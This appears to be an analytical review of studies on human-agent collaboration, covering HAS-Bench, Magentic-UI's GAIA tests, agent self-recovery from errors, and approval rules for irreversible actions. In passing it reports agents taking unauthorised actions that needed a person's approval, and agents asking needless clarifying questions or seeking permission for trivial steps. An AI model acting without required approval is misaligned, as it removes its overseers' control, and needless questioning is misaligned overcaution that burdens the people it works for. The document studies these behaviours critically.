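The analysts in the coin-toss trial took part in every decision but rarely departed from what the agent favoured. The amount of involvement was a poor guide to its effect, so the kind and timing may matter more. Comparing different kinds and timings means repeating the same tasks under each arrangement, which would take a lot of people's time. Wu and colleagues and Mozannar and colleagues therefore use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person's part.

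### From working alone to equal partnership

HAS-Bench consists of 397 tasks. In 225 of them, the agent serves customers of a shop, a phone company or an airline. The rest involve writing software (115), drafting research proposals (30) and bargaining (27). The benchmark distinguishes five levels of human agency:

| Level | Who does the work | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The agent alone | Yes |
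| Minimal input | The agent, with a person confirming key steps | No |
| Equal partnership | Both, going back and forth | Yes |
| Agent-assisted | The person leads and the agent helps | In a limited form |
| Human-driven | The person, with the agent on call | No |

Under full automation, the agent couldn't contact the user. Under equal partnership, it could ask for information, feedback or permission to act, and the user replied but didn't speak up unasked.

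Equal partnership raised the rate of complete success by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, lost 0.2. The paper also gives the share of each agent's failures that became successes. Together with the success rates, this is enough to work out how many successes became failures:

| Agent | Succeeded alone | Failures repaired | Successes damaged | Succeeded with the user |
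|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 73 of 307 (24%) | 22 of 90 (24%) | 141 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 80 of 341 (23%) | 26 of 56 (46%) | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 69 of 328 (21%) | 19 of 69 (28%) | 119 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73 | 55 of 324 (17%) | 38 of 73 (52%) | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 of 393 (1%) | 4 of 4 | 3 |

With GPT-4.1, the repair and damage rates were both 24%. When the two rates are equal, involvement helps only if the agent fails more often than it succeeds. GPT-4.1 succeeded alone in just 23% of the tasks, so there were far more failures to repair than successes to damage. If it had succeeded alone in 80% and the two rates had stayed the same, the team would have succeeded in only about 65%. No agent succeeded alone in more than 39% of any type of task, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a person joins an agent that is usually right.

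Some of the damage may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only once per arrangement. An agent that completes a task half the time could succeed alone and then fail with the user, even if the user did nothing wrong. Chance can also make an agent fail alone and then succeed with the user, so it inflates both rates but shouldn't favour either arrangement overall.

GPT-4.1's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 16.1% (five of 31 tasks) to 9.7% (three of 31) when it worked with the user. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that involvement did harm. The agent's average partial credit on the same tasks rose from 46% to 57%, so on average it met more of the requirements, though it met all of them less often.

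More involvement didn't reliably bring more success. When Llama wrote software, the user contributed 41% of the steps, but the agent produced something that could be assessed in only 36% of the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote research proposals, it made little use of the user and delivered a proposal in 87% of the tasks, but none of the proposals passed.

### Tasks that needed a person

The benchmark's design favours involvement. Wu and colleagues instructed the language models reviewing the tasks to exclude any that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could have completed identically on its own. The simulated users often held facts that the agent couldn't see, so a team outperforming an agent working alone is weak evidence of good teamwork.

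Wu and colleagues recognise this and restrict their comparison of different levels of agency to software and research, where the agent gets the specification or goal at the start. GPT-4.1's success rate still rose from 39% to 52% in software and from 13% to 67% in research. These gains are better evidence that a partner can improve work the agent could have attempted alone, although the user may still have known requirements that the request left out.

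The benchmark also measured safety on 35 tasks in which some actions required a person's approval. With equal partnership, the share of tasks without an unauthorised action rose by an average of 27 percentage points. Part of this gain follows from the design, because an agent working alone had no way to get approval and could avoid unauthorised actions only by not taking the actions that required it.

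### A message the agent didn't ask for

The agent-assisted level is supposed to mean that the person leads. In the experiment, it meant that the user sent one prepared message with relevant information at a fixed turn, besides answering the agent's requests. The agent's instructions told it to give such messages high priority. Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1:

| | Agent alone | Equal partnership | With the added message |
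|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research proposals | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The message turned 27 failures into successes but also 13 successes into failures. In software, it fixed 19 of 55 failures and caused 6 of 60 successes to fail, a clear improvement. In research, it fixed 8 of 10 failures but caused 7 of 20 successes to fail, for a net gain of one task. At the research rates, the message would do more harm than good if the team succeeded on more than about 70% of tasks without it, and the team's actual rate was 67%.

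A language model then classified the causes of damage in the 13 damaged tasks, attributing seven to messages that came too early and six to messages that were redundant or distracting. Six of the seven early messages were in research tasks, and five of the six redundant or distracting ones were in software tasks. The model classified none of the messages as misleading. If these classifications are correct, accurate information can damage a task when it comes at a bad time or repeats what the agent already has.

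However, the model attributed none of the failures to anything unrelated to the message. With only one run per task, some of the 13 would probably have failed anyway, so the audit may overstate how many failures the message caused. A fixed message is also a poor imitation of leadership, because a real person could look at the agent's progress before deciding whether to write, and might choose a better or worse moment.

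### Questions, feedback and permission

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 only one kind of involvement at a time: clarification, feedback or control. They sorted the tasks into six groups by what each task required from the user. The figures below are the share of the agent's failures that became successes, except in the last group, where they are the share of tasks without an unauthorised action.

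| What the task required | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the agent couldn't see | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| A requirement nobody had stated | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Input from several people | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Repeated checks of the work | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| A response to a changed goal | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| Approval of a risky action | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

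Clarification worked best when the agent needed a fact or an unstated requirement before it committed to a solution. Feedback worked best when there was already something to correct, or when several people's wishes had to fit together. These differences make sense, but some are based on only a few tasks. Only 18 tasks involved a changed goal, for example, and the percentages exclude those the agent completed alone.

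Allowing all three kinds of involvement did worse than the best single kind in five of the six groups. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra kinds can bring redundant or badly timed exchanges. But this comparison favours the single kinds, because it uses the best of their three results, chosen after the results were known. Compared with the average of the three, allowing all of them did better in five groups and about a point worse in the other. A developer who doesn't know in advance what a task will require therefore has little reason to rule out any kind.

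Control alone prevented every unauthorised action, but it led to the lowest partial credit on those tasks, 39% compared with 47% when all three kinds of involvement were available. An agent that can only ask for permission may stay within its limits but not finish the task.

Having a channel also doesn't mean that the agent uses it well. In the software tasks under equal partnership, a language model rated GPT-4.1's questions 0.99 out of 1 on average, but rated its requests for permission only 0.15, where a low score means asking about trivial actions. The language model also found that the agent acted on 20% of the feedback it received. In research, the agent acted on 54%.

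Telling an agent to ask less may not solve the problem of needless questions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied small models that ask them. A typical request was to send "the Sam draft" when there was only one draft for Sam. Four models asked for clarification in 84% to 90% of such clear cases, and a fifth did so in 36%. These rates aren't typical, because the researchers looked for models with this fault and used five of the 13 families they considered. An instruction in the prompt increased the burden on a simulated supervisor.

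Zavattari and colleagues found from the internal activity of four of the models that these models had correctly represented the request as clear, so better detection of ambiguity would not have fixed them. The fix that worked altered a model's activity only when the model represented the request as clear but was about to ask a question. This removed most of the supervisor's burden and kept the useful questions.

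### Different people, real and simulated

The simulated user's manner also affected the results. For each type of task, Wu and colleagues wrote three personalities with the same goal and private information. For software tasks, these were a novice who gave little detail, a senior reviewer who gave a lot, and an impatient "speed hacker".

| Task | Gap in success between the best and worst personality |
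|---|---|
| Phone service | 2.6 points |
| Shop | 3.7 points |
| Airline | 6.5 points |
| Software | 21.8 points |
| Research proposals | 33.4 points |
| Bargaining | 63.0 points |

In software, the gap between personalities was larger than GPT-4.1's 13-point gain from having a partner. The user's share of the steps hardly differed between personalities, so the gap came from how users took part and not how much. In bargaining, a stubborn opponent unsurprisingly makes agreement less likely than a cooperative one. An average over simulated users could therefore be a poor guide for a team whose members differ from those users.

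The size of the benefit also depended heavily on which model played the simulated user. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 tasks with four different models in that role. Agents always completed more tasks with a user than alone. As the agent, GPT-4.1 completed 9 tasks alone and between 16 and 24 with a user. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 5 alone, 7 with a user based on the same model, and 13 with one based on GPT-4.1.

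None of these checks compares the simulated users with real people. Human reviewers passed 91% of the 79 benchmark tasks they examined, but they assessed whether the tasks were realistic and well made, not whether the simulated users behaved like people. A simulated user has no other work to do and doesn't get tired of approving things. It also can't notice a problem on its own screen and stop the agent, as real customers and colleagues sometimes do. The simulations are most useful for comparing designs, and much less reliable for predicting how much an actual workforce would gain.

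### What a few requests for help were worth

The agent in Magentic-UI is instructed to exhaust its other options before asking the person for help. Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and two simulated users stood in for the person. One ran on o4-mini, a more capable model, and the other ran on GPT-4o but could see a solution plan written by a person.

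| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 49 (30.3%) | None |
| User with a more capable model | 69 (42.6%) | About 7 (4.3%) |
| User with the solution plan | 84 (51.9%) | About 16 (10%) |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light involvement can greatly improve an agent's results. But besides helping when the agent asked, the users commented on its plan before it began and answered the question themselves if it gave no final answer. Help in seven tasks can account for at most seven of the 20 additional correct answers, so most of the first gain must have come from these other contributions or from chance.

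The user with the solution plan supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, or about 29, and the plans often contained the correct answer. Up to 29 of the 35 additional correct answers could therefore have come from the user replacing the agent rather than working with it. The researchers tried to stop the user from giving answers away, but the user still did so in 6% of the tasks in which the agent gave the final answer.

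Another likely explanation for the gain from the more capable user is that its underlying model is better at the task. Magentic-UI running on o4-mini with no user answered 42.5% of a separate set of GAIA questions correctly, almost exactly the team's 42.6%. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it shows no sign of complementary performance. An organisation with access to the better model might do just as well by running the agent on it.

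Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time and offer any kind of input. That follows only if unrequested input never does harm, but the added message in HAS-Bench damaged 13 tasks, and real people in the plan-editing experiment damaged correct plans.

### Errors that agents fix by themselves

An agent that makes a mistake may correct it before a person needs to step in. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

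In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and eventually returned to the airline's site to continue the search. A person watching could have saved it a few steps, but the mistake did no lasting harm.

| Agent | Tasks | Errors that it recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 46% |
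| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 66% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 33% |

The first three agents worked on largely the same tasks, so their rates are comparable. GPT-5 worked on different tasks with a different interface, and its records included no screenshots, so its lower rate doesn't mean that it is worse at correcting itself.

Recovery was usually quick. The median was two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the website tasks, though the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. These figures give a person some idea of how long to wait before helping. On the desktop and browser tasks, agents fixed 55% of errors without help, at least half of those within two steps. If an error remains after two steps, the chance that the agent will ever fix it drops to about 38% or less, so the case for helping grows quickly with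 time.

Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. This suggests that one uncorrected error can be as damaging as several. The figures don't show that recovery caused the success, because easier tasks may produce both more recoveries and more successes.

Duan and colleagues argue that agents may also learn from recovering from their own errors. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. But an agent may just keep making one kind of mistake that is easy to fix, which would produce the same pattern. If agents do learn from correcting themselves, a person who always steps in first would prevent that learning.

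### When to stop waiting

A person deciding whether to wait would need to know which errors the agent will fix on its own. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which predicts this from the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. They tested it on 238 errors, 94 of which the agent never fixed. Based on the published rates, ReCoF would have called for help about 95 times, about 65 of them for errors the agent never fixed and 30 for errors it would have fixed. ReCoF would have missed the other 29 errors that the agent never fixed.

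Whether these predictions are good enough depends on the harm an error could do. Let q be the chance that the agent won't recover, H the harm if it doesn't, and c the cost of interrupting. If help always works and waiting has no other cost, interrupting pays when qH > c, so the harm must be more than 1/q times the cost. The predictor's results give these thresholds:

| | Errors that never resolved | Interrupt if the harm is more than |
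|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 39% | 2.5 times the cost of interrupting |
| ReCoF predicts recovery | 20% | 5 times the cost |
| ReCoF predicts no recovery | 69% | 1.5 times the cost |

ReCoF's prediction matters only when the harm from waiting is between about 1.5 and 5 times the harm from interrupting. Below that range, the person should wait whatever ReCoF predicts, and above it they should step in. ReCoF would be less useful in practice, because the researchers gave it the location of each error. In real use, a person or system would first have to notice the error. Duan and colleagues also didn't carry out any interventions, so they can't show whether help at the predicted moments would have improved the results.

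When an action can't be undone, the person has to see it before it happens, even if the agent is very likely to be right. A high chance that the agent will recover from a mistake is no reason to wait before stepping in. The address-bar mistake only wasted a few steps. But if the agent had bought a ticket to the wrong city, noticed at the next step and then bought the right one, it would have recovered and the traveller would still have paid for both tickets.

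Magentic-UI applies this idea by sorting actions into three groups. Actions that are always reversible, such as scrolling, run automatically. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, require approval. Other actions are irreversible only in some cases. Clicking a button, for example, may open a menu or complete a purchase. For these, a language model determines whether approval is needed, so the system depends on that model to classify each action correctly.

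The 12 people who used Magentic-UI for the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks mostly wanted to save their attention for important decisions. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, while four specifically supported approval for actions such as payments. Three disliked having to approve a change of plan that they had just requested. But two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary, and five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague.

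Another option is for the agent to ask for help after a set number of failed attempts or a set time. Elapsed time gives some indication of failure. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. A limit on failed attempts works only if the agent can tell that it has failed. In a set of web games that display a password on success, the agent made a new plan in 53% of tasks, which is about how often it failed. Most tasks have no such signal, so an agent that finds the wrong price without noticing won't count it as a failure or ask for help.

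Mozannar and colleagues used informal testing to develop their rule for when to ask. They point out that such rules are hard to optimise because nobody has reliable data on the right moment to interrupt a person.

### Should a person be involved by default?

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues argue that before pursuing full autonomy, developers should build systems in which people and agents work together. Zou and Huang also worked on HAS-Bench, which is one of the most direct tests of that view. Mozannar and colleagues similarly expect that even as agents improve, people will still be needed to resolve ambiguities and keep control over what agents do for them.

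Duan and colleagues favour selective involvement, in which the agent continues by itself while it is likely to recover and a person helps with the errors that are likely to remain. The two positions can lead to the same design for risky actions. They differ most on ordinary work, where the default under selective involvement is to leave the agent alone until there is a reason to step in, rather than to involve a person.

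HAS-Bench supports the first position for weak agents on tasks that need something from a person. Four of the five models gained from a partner, and agents took fewer unauthorised actions. But its tasks were chosen because they needed a person, and the agents working alone failed most of them. At the damage rates in the first table of results, a partner would make most of those agents worse once they could complete about half of their tasks on their own. Stronger agents might use help better, which would lower the damage rate, but the benchmark includes no agent strong enough to test this.

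Collaboration may be the right starting point while agents fail often, but the same collaboration can become a burden as they improve. A default chosen for a weak agent therefore needs retesting with each stronger one.

The evidence for selective involvement is also incomplete. About half of the errors in Duan and colleagues' data resolved themselves, so correcting every one would waste effort. But their predictor missed about three in ten of the errors that persisted, even though it was given the errors' locations. An agent left to decide when to involve a person can also misjudge when it needs help. Claude Sonnet 4 finished its research proposals with little help when it needed more, while GPT-4.1 asked for permission to do trivial things.

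The results favour selective involvement for ordinary work, as long as the agent gets the person's facts and preferences at the start. Asking for a travel date gives the agent information it can't work out by itself, while routine approval of every later step usually doesn't. The case for involving a person by default is much stronger for payments, deletions and other actions that can't be undone. These actions should always require the person's approval, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for it.
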